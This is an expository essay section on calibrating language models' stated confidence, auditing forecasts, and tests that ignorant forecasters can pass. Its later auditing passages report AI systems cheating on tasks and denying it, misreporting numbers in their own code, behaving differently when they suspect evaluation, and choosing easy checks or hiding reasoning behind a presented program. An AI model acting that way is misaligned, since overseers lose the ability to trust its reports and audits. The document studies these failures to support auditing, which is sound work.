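In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show that rewarding a model only for right answers can badly distort its confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they deleted one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training raised its accuracy from 40% to 63%, but its calibration error afterwards was 37 points, equal to the share of questions it got wrong. A model with the same accuracy that claimed certainty every time would have the same error. On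 six other datasets, the calibration error rose from 40 points before training to 46 after.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, which they call RLCR, is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))².

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. These are its rewards for four possible statements of confidence:

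| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, if an answer's chance of being right is p and the model's stated confidence is q, the expected reward is p² − (p − q)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, because the second term is then zero. With q equal to p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right it can estimate more exactly.

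An answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, but Damani and colleagues argue that it still makes sense to speak of its chance of being right, because a predictor with limited information can be uncertain. In practice, training can only push the stated confidence q towards the share of right answers among cases that the model can't tell apart. A credence trained this way reflects a frequency, at least for questions like the training questions.

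RLCR cut the calibration error from 37 points to 3 on the paragraph questions, with an accuracy of 62%, and from 26 points to 10 on mathematics. The RLCR prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The same instruction only reduced the ordinary model's error to 34 points, while the RLCR model had an error of 9 points without that analysis. Training also made the model more coherent. When it gave several different answers to the same question, its confidence in them summed to about 1 on the training task, though to more than 1 on other tasks.

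Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that is algebraically the same and got a similar result, a fall from 38 points to 5. The share of the model's wrong answers that came with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% before training to 4% afterwards.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached this reward from a different starting point. They imagined a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

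Wu and colleagues first gave the model a random threshold with each question, but it learned to decline about equally often whatever the threshold was. So they had it state a confidence instead, and scored it as if it had answered at every threshold below that confidence and declined at every threshold above. They then averaged the scores over all thresholds. After a rescaling that leaves the incentives at each threshold unchanged, this average is the RLCR reward. Users who differ in how much they mind a mistake can therefore use the same calibrated confidence and each choose a threshold later.

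Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its calibration error fell from 63 points to 18, close to GPT-5's 16. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the error fell from 82 points to 46. The skill did transfer between subjects, as they claim, but the model got only 6% of the SimpleQA questions right and must have stated a confidence of around 50% on average, when saying 6% every time would have made it almost perfectly calibrated.

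In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B's stated confidence without training its answers. The model first wrote an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 10. If q is the probability the model gave to its answer being right, the reward was ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, with a limit to stop it from going to minus infinity. On trivia questions, the calibration error fell from 35 points to 2. Before training, the model had mostly stated confidences of 8 or above. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 59% of the time before training (counting ties as half) and 86% afterwards.

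### How the training goes wrong

The log score would have been dangerous if Bani-Harouni and colleagues had also let the training change the answers, because a model can earn a perfect log score by deliberately writing a wrong answer and giving it no confidence. The Brier penalty has the same weakness if it is weighted too heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* which rewards avoid this. Under the RLCR reward, a model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², which is never below the 0 it would get for a deliberate error. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, it is −0.12, so the model would score higher by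 answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions with deleted paragraphs, much like those in the RLCR experiment:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR reward | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

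The doubled penalty reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The results varied a lot between datasets. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems and made hardly any difference on another.

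Even a safe reward can teach the model too little, because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states. If it states 0.95 in 98 of 100 attempts, training will rarely reward it for stating 0.4, even when 0.4 would earn more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open-weight models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before any such training. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used only a few high values. Its success rate was 39% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

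Their fix is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 were right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value, and it learns to imitate the reasoning in the right responses only. With this fine-tuning first, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14 points to 9 on mathematics, and from 31 to 18 on other subjects. Four other training methods also improved.

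Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, blame writing the confidence as text. They reserve two entries in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the confidence from their relative probability. This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. In mathematics, the method gave users 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR. But reading the confidence requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial assistants don't offer.

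Asking a model for the probabilities of several answers, instead of just one, can also improve calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models list all the plausible answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. On open-ended questions, this reduced the calibration error of an RLCR-trained 4-billion-parameter model from 25 points to 9. Without the "None of the above" option, models without extra training became more overconfident, presumably because they had to divide all the probability among the answers they had thought of. *RL-ARC* (2026), a successor to RLCR, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

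### Correcting the numbers from outside

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that calibration has to come from outside the model. They are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and propose a different kind of model for quantitative decisions. They say a language model has learned how people express confidence, and its stated confidence is only more text. The training results count against the strongest form of this argument, because a reward can tie that text to how often the answers are right. But many users of commercial assistants can't retrain them, so an outside correction is their only option.

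The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A classifier gives each possible answer i a raw score z_i, and normally turns the scores into probabilities by the formula e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T first. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The analyst chooses the T that gives the held-out answers the highest total log-probability. (The temperature setting for an assistant's output uses the same formula, but here the answers stay as they are.)

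For a single stated confidence, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

This correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model that had been rewarded only for right answers. On medical exam questions, the best T was about 48, which squeezed all the model's confidences into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. The new confidences better matched how often the model was right, but they were no better than the old ones for choosing which answers a doctor should check.

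Temperature scaling also can't take a confidence from above 50% to below it. If an assistant states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 20% of the time, even a very large T only lowers that confidence to about 50%. Platt scaling solves this by adding a constant, so that the new log-odds are a × (old log-odds) + b. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted corrections to half of the answers from two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on the other half. On questions about obscure facts, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B from 57 points to 30, while Platt scaling reduced it to less than 1.

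Platt scaling usually keeps the order too. It did so for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). If an assistant's confidence carries no information, the best correction gives every answer nearly the same number. The assistant is then perfectly calibrated in the same way as the coin in the web service example.

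### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a list that should contain the right one. Suppose the team running the web service wants an assistant to list possible causes of each outage, and wants 90% of the lists to include the real cause. The team has records of 19 past outages that were not in the assistant's training data.

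1. For each past outage, the assistant gives a probability to every possible cause. The team records 1 minus the probability of the real cause as that outage's score, so a high score means that the assistant did badly.
2. The team sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 18th as the cut-off, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If the result is not a whole number, the team rounds up. Say the 18th score is 0.85.
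3. For a new outage, the team lists every cause whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the assistant now gives a probability of 0.52 to a full disk, 0.27 to a bad release, 0.12 to a network fault and 0.09 to an expired certificate, the list contains the full disk and the bad release.

Suppose the 19 old outages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 20 could have occurred is equally probable. Then the new outage's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The list includes the real cause exactly when that score has one of the lowest 18 ranks, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The 90% holds even if the assistant's probabilities are bad, but the lists will then be long.

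In symbols, for n held-out cases and an accepted error rate α,

P(the real answer to case n + 1 is on its list) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is taken over the drawing of the held-out cases as well as the new one. So the guarantee is about coverage on average, over cases drawn like the held-out ones. It doesn't give the real cause of this particular outage a 90% chance of being a full disk or a bad release. An unusual outage might have a much lower chance, and a routine one a much higher chance.

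The cut-off also depends on which outages happened to be in the records. With 19 outages, the share of future lists that include the real cause averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 outages, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

The guarantee covers outages on average, and someone who holds credences could fairly object that the team has to deal with this one. But the guarantee requires no prior and no true hypothesis. It rests on one assumption, which has consequences the team can check by counting how many later lists contain the real cause.

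### The two routes on the same tasks

Few studies compare the routes directly. The closest comparisons come from the RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* experiments, which included separate estimators trained to predict whether an answer was right. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model that needs only the text of the question and answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small probe on the model's internal activity, which is not a black-box method. The table shows calibration errors in points. The first four rows come from Damani and colleagues, using the better of their two classifiers in each row, and the last three come from Bani-Harouni and colleagues.

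| Trained on | Tested on | Model trained to state its confidence | Separate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | Paragraph questions | 3 | 7 |
| Paragraph questions | Six other datasets | 21 | 24 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 25 | 27 |
| Trivia | Trivia | 2 | 2 |
| Trivia | Medical exams | 11 | 21 |
| Trivia | Common-sense questions | 29 | 48 |

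On familiar questions, the trained models and the separate estimators perform about equally well. In mathematics, the separate classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the trained model, though it requires running a second model. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models did better in every row of the table. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate estimators, because the researchers applied them to the new subjects without refitting them. An operator with a few hundred marked answers from the new subject could refit a classifier or a Platt correction in much less time than it takes to retrain an assistant.

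*Wired for Overconfidence* compared correction by Platt scaling with altering the internal activity that produces a model's inflated confidence. Platt scaling gave the lower calibration error on all four combinations of model and dataset. Corrections can also be combined with changes to the model. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies corrections both to Llama 3.3 70B and to versions of it that the researchers had already modified to improve its confidence.

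### New questions, long answers and uneven errors

Both routes depend on the next questions resembling the earlier ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's calibration error on programming tasks was 8 points after training on programming but 23 after training on mathematics. Training the *Rewarding Doubt* model on trivia did not lower its error on common-sense questions. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), corrected confidences should likewise stay reliable only on new data like the held-out data. Conformal prediction also has this limitation. If a new data centre brings outages with causes that the assistant underrates, the cut-off of 0.85 provides no guarantee for those outages.

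The assistant can also change while the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the effect of changing eight small models after calibration, either by adjusting the randomness of their output or by compressing their weights to save memory. Both changes are routine for a company running an assistant, but they altered the scores enough that the original tests substantially overstated the lists' reliability. A company that updates its assistant therefore has to collect new scores, and a customer who doesn't know about the update won't realize they need to do the same.

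A single confidence for a long answer doesn't show which of its thirty claims is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence for every step of a solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. They first calculated the confidence for the whole answer by multiplying the confidences for its steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution, but each step still looks fairly safe. Multiplying also assumes that errors are independent, when errors in one solution tend to occur together. Using the lowest step confidence instead pushed the model to single out its weakest step. The calibration error for individual steps was 46 points for the untrained model, 31 with multiplication and 26 with the lowest confidence.

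Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A small probe used the model's activity at the marker to determine whether to look up more information. Together, the marker and probe caught 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training.

A conformal method for long answers can score each claim and delete those that score below a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off so that 90% of the shortened held-out answers contain no false claim. Someone must first check every claim in the held-out answers, and the deletions may leave very little of a weak assistant's answers.

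Averages can also hide much worse results for one group of users. Suppose an assistant tells every user it is 80% confident, and it is right 85% of the time for the four fifths of users who write in English but 60% of the time for the rest. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Conformal lists can likewise reach 90% coverage overall with 95% for the first group and 70% for the second.

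Training with the scoring-rule reward pushes a model somewhat toward fixing this, since stating 85% to one group and 60% to the other would get a higher reward. But a small group contributes little to the total reward, and the model can distinguish the groups only if something in the question reveals which one applies. With conformal prediction, the developer can restore the guarantee within each group by identifying the groups in advance and setting a separate cut-off for each. This takes at least nine held-out cases per group for 90% lists, and many more for a cut-off that doesn't depend heavily on which cases were held out.

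### How often current assistants guess

The training experiments with RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and behavioural calibration used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. The most recent figures for those assistants measure how often they guess, rather than how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

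The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. It leaves out every question that the model got right. Of the remaining questions, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. So GPT-6.2 Astra was not wrong 59% of the time. Two imaginary assistants, each answering 100 questions, show how misleading that reading would be:

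| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| B | 30 | 7 | 63 | 10% | 19% |

Assistant B has a much lower hallucination rate than the other assistant, but its answers are three times as likely to be wrong. An assistant that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

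The hallucination rate can't measure calibration because it doesn't use stated confidence. Assistant A would have been almost perfectly calibrated if it had stated 94% confidence in every answer, and slightly overconfident if it had stated 100%, but its hallucination rate would have been 60% either way. Whether an assistant should guess also depends on how much a mistake matters. Under Wu and colleagues' scoring, a user who loses only a quarter of a point for a wrong answer should want every guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated assistant serving that user would guess often.

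Measuring calibration requires a stated confidence for every answer, right or wrong. Wu and colleagues collected these on SimpleQA for the leading assistants of 2025. The calibration error was 10 points for GPT-5, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, 31 for Grok 4 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the questions wrong, so it must have stated near certainty almost every time, as did the small Qwen model that had learned from right answers alone. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now declines nearly all the questions it can't answer, but we can't tell from this whether its stated confidence in its other answers has become more accurate.

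## What an auditor can verify in each design

Artificial Analysis had no access to assistants' inner workings when it measured how often they guess. A regulator or customer auditing a system's uncertainty often lacks that access too. If the system reports credences, the auditor gets a list of its forecasts and what happened. If the system fits explicit models instead, the auditor may also get the program and its data.

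### What a record of forecasts can establish

An auditor can test coherence before any outcomes are known, but testing calibration requires outcomes, often many of them. Suppose a system gives the web service a 70% chance of failing on each of 100 days. Even if 70% is correct, the share of days with a failure has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the auditor could easily mistake a real rate of 65% for 70%. With 1,000 days, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points.

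Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose a guardrail gives each action it approves a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. If the real chance were 3 in 1,000, 1,000 approved actions would still have a 5% chance of causing no harm. An auditor who sees no harm in 1,000 actions can therefore rule out only chances above about 3 in 1,000.

### Why the system can't warn of its own miscalibration

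An auditor can't find out whether a coherent system that gets regular feedback is well calibrated by asking it how likely its forecasts are to be miscalibrated. By Dawid's theorem, the system must put the long-run chance at zero, however bad its forecasts are.

His theorem applies to test days picked by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the day before each one. Let p be the share of test days on which the event happened, and π the average forecast for them. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, p − π goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of test days grows.

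In the proof, the error on each event is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, this error averages zero given the information it has, because the forecast is its probability for the event. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so after k test days the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), which falls to 2.5 percentage points after 400 days.

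Suppose the system forecasts the service's response time each day by giving a median, a value that the real time is equally likely to fall above or below. If the real time is above the median on 80 of 100 days, something is clearly wrong. By the system's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was about one in two billion. The system can raise tomorrow's median in response, but it must still assign probability exactly 1/2 to the real time being above the new median.

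A coherent system can't apply a correction like Platt scaling to its own forecasts. If events it gave a 30% chance have happened 20% of the time, an outsider would adjust its next 30% forecast to 20%. But the system's 30% forecast already takes that record into account, and it can't assign two probabilities to one event on the same information.

Dawid found this hard to accept because he thought nobody should give probability zero to something that could well happen, as miscalibration could. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, saw no problem, because someone with a complete prior has already decided how to respond to every possible record, and a bad one gives them no reason to do anything else. But Kadane also said that writing down such a prior is beyond human ability. An AI system can only approximate one too, which is a good reason for somebody else to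 check it.

Dawid compared a forecaster's probabilities to a medical diagnosis program, which people use tentatively and modify or discard when its predictions conflict with reality. He thought forecasters should treat their probabilities the same way, even though this is incoherent, and he admitted that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

The theorem applies only if the forecaster learns the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster need not expect to be calibrated. Suppose an assistant answers a batch of obscure questions from one source, which it thinks is equally likely to be good, making 80% of its answers right, or poor, making 60% right. It should state 70% confidence in every answer, but be certain that this is 10 points too high or too low. Assistants often don't find out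 whether they were right, so asking one about its calibration can sometimes be useful.

### Passing a calibration test with no knowledge

Dawid wondered whether some prior could avoid the problem by taking account of its own calibration record, but Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. An imaginary opponent could make any fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated by causing the service to fail exactly when the forecast probability of failure is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% would then be followed by a failure, and no other forecast would be, so the calibration error would be at least 50 percentage points.

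Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, solved this problem by randomising the forecasts. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which decides what happens. If Nature has to act before seeing which forecast was drawn, the forecaster can make its calibration error as small as it likes, whatever Nature does and even if the forecaster knows nothing about the events. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result couldn't be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report.

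Hart's own proof is short and uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers finite games in which the players can randomise. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could announce the real probability each day, rounded to the nearest value on a grid, and be calibrated. So for every strategy of Nature's, some forecasting strategy works. The theorem implies that a single forecasting strategy must then work against all of Nature's strategies. With N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so reducing it to 10 percentage points takes at most 1,000 days.

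This proves that a strategy exists without giving one. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, supply a simple recipe. For each possible forecast, the forecaster keeps track of a gap, the number of events that followed that forecast minus the number it implied. Say the system has forecast 0.4 on 20 days and the service failed on 11 of them. The forecast implied 8 failures, so the gap is +3. It has also forecast 0.5 on 20 days, of which 9 had failures instead of 10, so that gap is −1. Each day the forecaster does the following:

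1. If some forecast has a gap of zero, use it. Forecasts it has never used count.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts with a positive gap at the lower one and a negative gap at the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because the gap at 0 can't be negative and the gap at 1 can't be positive.
3. Pick one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

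If every forecast has a nonzero gap, the system could therefore choose 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. To see whether the record will get worse, multiply each gap by the new error and average:

failure: ¼ × 3 × 0.6 + ¾ × (−1) × 0.5 = 0.075

no failure: ¼ × 3 × (−0.4) + ¾ × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.075

The answer is the same either way, and it is small because the two forecasts are only 0.1 apart. Forecasting 0.4 with probability 1 could have given 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Making the grid finer can bring the long-run calibration error arbitrarily close to zero.

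Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster only repairs its past record. They think it makes the good calibration of well-known election and sports forecasters less surprising, though they don't suggest that anyone uses the trick deliberately.

Calibration is still useful to anyone who relies on the forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than it predicted. When a much more accurate and well-calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped ordering extra. If both models had been calibrated, the team could have used either one's forecasts without adjusting them.

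### Tests that are harder to pass by ignorance

A different pass-or-fail test won't necessarily expose an ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered every test that takes forecasts and outcomes and passes a forecaster who announces the real probabilities. He proved that for any such test, some forecasting strategy passes on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Since a forecaster who knew the real probabilities could pass by announcing them, the theorem implies that a single randomised strategy can pass whatever those probabilities are.

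An auditor can avoid this result by using a test that sometimes fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For example, a test that requires a mean Brier score below 0.2 would fail an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses, who would score 0.25. Suppose the web service fails on half of all days, but in clusters, so that each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A forecaster who knows this scores 0.16 and passes, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 and fails, though both are perfectly calibrated.

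The auditor can't set the threshold without knowing how predictable the service is, so it is easier to compare several forecasters on the same questions. They should submit sealed forecasts, because a forecaster who sees a rival's numbers can copy them and correct any miscalibration in them. Hart mentions a method that is guaranteed to beat any rival's Brier score by the rival's calibration error.

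The days on which two forecasters disagree are especially informative. If one said 70% and the other 30% on the same 40 days, the first implies 28 failures and the second 12, with a standard deviation of about 3 in each case. The actual count must differ from at least one of these by 8 or more, which is over two standard deviations. An ignorant forecaster can correct its overall record, but its forecasts on those days won't match the events if its rival knows the real probabilities.

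By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on every set of days that someone selects in advance, so an auditor can fairly test any of them. Dawid's example is a forecaster that assumes days are independent and, after r failures in n days, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). On the clustered service, its forecasts settle near 50% and failures happen on half of all days, so it looks calibrated. But on days after a failure, the service fails 80% of the time while the forecasts stay near 50%.

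The days to be checked have to be chosen before their outcomes are known. Otherwise, an auditor could make any forecaster look bad by picking only days when nothing happened, and a company could make almost any forecaster look good by choosing which days to disclose.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still pass a calibration test if it knows the subgroups and tracks its calibration gap in each one. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster could simultaneously pass every calibration test a computer can run, but no computer could carry out the strategy. A real system can track only some subgroups. Twenty yes-or-no features of a question define over a million combinations, and the auditor can keep secret which ones to test.

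The auditor also runs short of data. Splitting 1,000 forecasts into 50 equal subgroups leaves only 20 in each. At the 5% level, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail in two or three subgroups by chance, so the auditor must correct for multiple tests, as CriticAL does. If a system stays calibrated in every subgroup its users care about, they have most of what they want from it, however it produces its forecasts.

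There are also tests that pass forecasters who know the true probabilities and that ignorant forecasters can't game. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) that such tests must use forecasts conditional on data that haven't arrived yet, and they constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). A human expert could hardly say what they would forecast after every possible history, but an auditor with a frozen copy of an AI system could collect its forecasts for as many invented histories as time allowed. Most audits have to finish by a fixed date, though, and the minimax argument still defeats any test with that limit.

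### Reading the program and rerunning the checks

With an explicit model, an auditor can find problems before any new outcomes arrive. For example, an auditor can see from the code of the web service's Poisson model that the model makes no allowance for bursts of failures. If the system reported only credences, the auditor could learn this only by asking for the probability of a very bad day.

An auditor who has the data, the prior and the code can rerun the posterior predictive checks and add new ones. Each check covers only one statistic, so the new ones should use statistics that matter for the system's job.

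Results from checks that the system chose itself are much weaker evidence than results from checks the auditor chose. Suppose a model would fail 30 of 100 reasonable checks. The system could still truthfully report ten passes. If the auditor picked ten of the 100 at random, the model would have about a 2% chance of passing them all. This selection needn't be deliberate, because a system rewarded when its models pass their checks may learn to prefer easy ones.

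An auditor also has reason to doubt what systems say about their own work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may have missed some.

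The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a case closer to statistics. peralice found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that made a real difference to what the code did. peralice had at first relied on the model's descriptions and assumed that the graders were wrong to flag it. An auditor can guard against such misreporting by running the code, but only if the design produces code.

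Repeated revision can let a bad model pass a check by luck, even if everyone is honest. Suppose each bad version has a 10% chance of passing. If the system tries 20 of them and their results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Real revisions resemble each other, so the chance is usually lower, but the final model still looks better than it is. The auditor therefore needs a log of the rejected versions as well as the final one.

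If the company revises its model 20 times, each time after learning that it failed on the same held-out data, those data no longer provide an independent test. The safest data are those that didn't exist when the company submitted the model. The web service produces a new observation every day, but an auditor might have to wait years for new data on rare surgical complications.

The auditor should also write down the statistics and thresholds before seeing the results. Dawid similarly argued that a surprising failure casts doubt on a forecaster's probabilities, at least if someone chose the test in advance. Fixing the tests in advance makes it harder to find unexpected problems, such as the bump in the income and voting data. An auditor can look for those separately and then confirm them on new data.

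### Whether the program produces the answers

A system could write and fit a good program but tell the user something else. For the ten days of failures, the fitted Poisson model gives an 85% chance of at least one failure tomorrow. If the system tells its user 60%, the number didn't come straight from the program. The auditor can also double the program's failure rate and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the program.

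Current models can do a lot of reasoning that nobody sees. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model could reach a forecast without using a program, then present the program as its justification. Developers can rule this out for a single number by having ordinary code copy the program's output to the user. Ruling it out is harder for advice in which the number is only one consideration.

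### When the system suspects an audit

Both kinds of audit assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

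Test awareness does not always change a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but published little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

peralice did measure an effect. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, this fell to 7%. The same line had barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

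None of these results concern stated confidence, but an assistant could give cautious probabilities in a test and bolder ones to customers, which would make its test record misleading. An auditor could check for this by asking the same questions with and without signs of a test and comparing the answers. A better safeguard is to sample forecasts from ordinary use and score them once the outcomes are known, because there is then no separate test for the assistant to recognise.

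An advantage of explicit models is that something like a Poisson formula can't detect an audit, so a frozen program behaves the same way for the auditor and the customer. But the language model that writes the program, chooses its checks and decides when to replace it could still behave differently under audit. The auditor should therefore take the program from the live system and get a record of which version was running when.

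| | System that reports credences | System that fits explicit models |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor can see | Whether the forecasts are coherent and, once outcomes are known, how calibrated and accurate they are | The assumptions, the code, the fitted values, and how simulated data differ from real data |
| What data the audit needs | Many forecasts from ordinary use, with outcomes for each subgroup, and rivals' forecasts on the same questions | The program in use, the data behind it, a log of earlier versions and checks, and new data |
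| Which errors it can miss | Ignorance hidden by good calibration, errors in untested subgroups, and wrong probabilities for rare events | Misfits that the chosen statistics don't reveal, wrong assumptions about events not yet in the data, and answers that don't come from the program |
| What could change under audit | The credences themselves | The language model's choice of program and checks, but not a frozen program |

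## Agents that plan with beliefs or with fitted models

An agent that plans has to compare the outcomes of possible actions before it takes one, while an auditor can wait for outcomes before judging a forecast. The agent will also see only what follows the action it picks.

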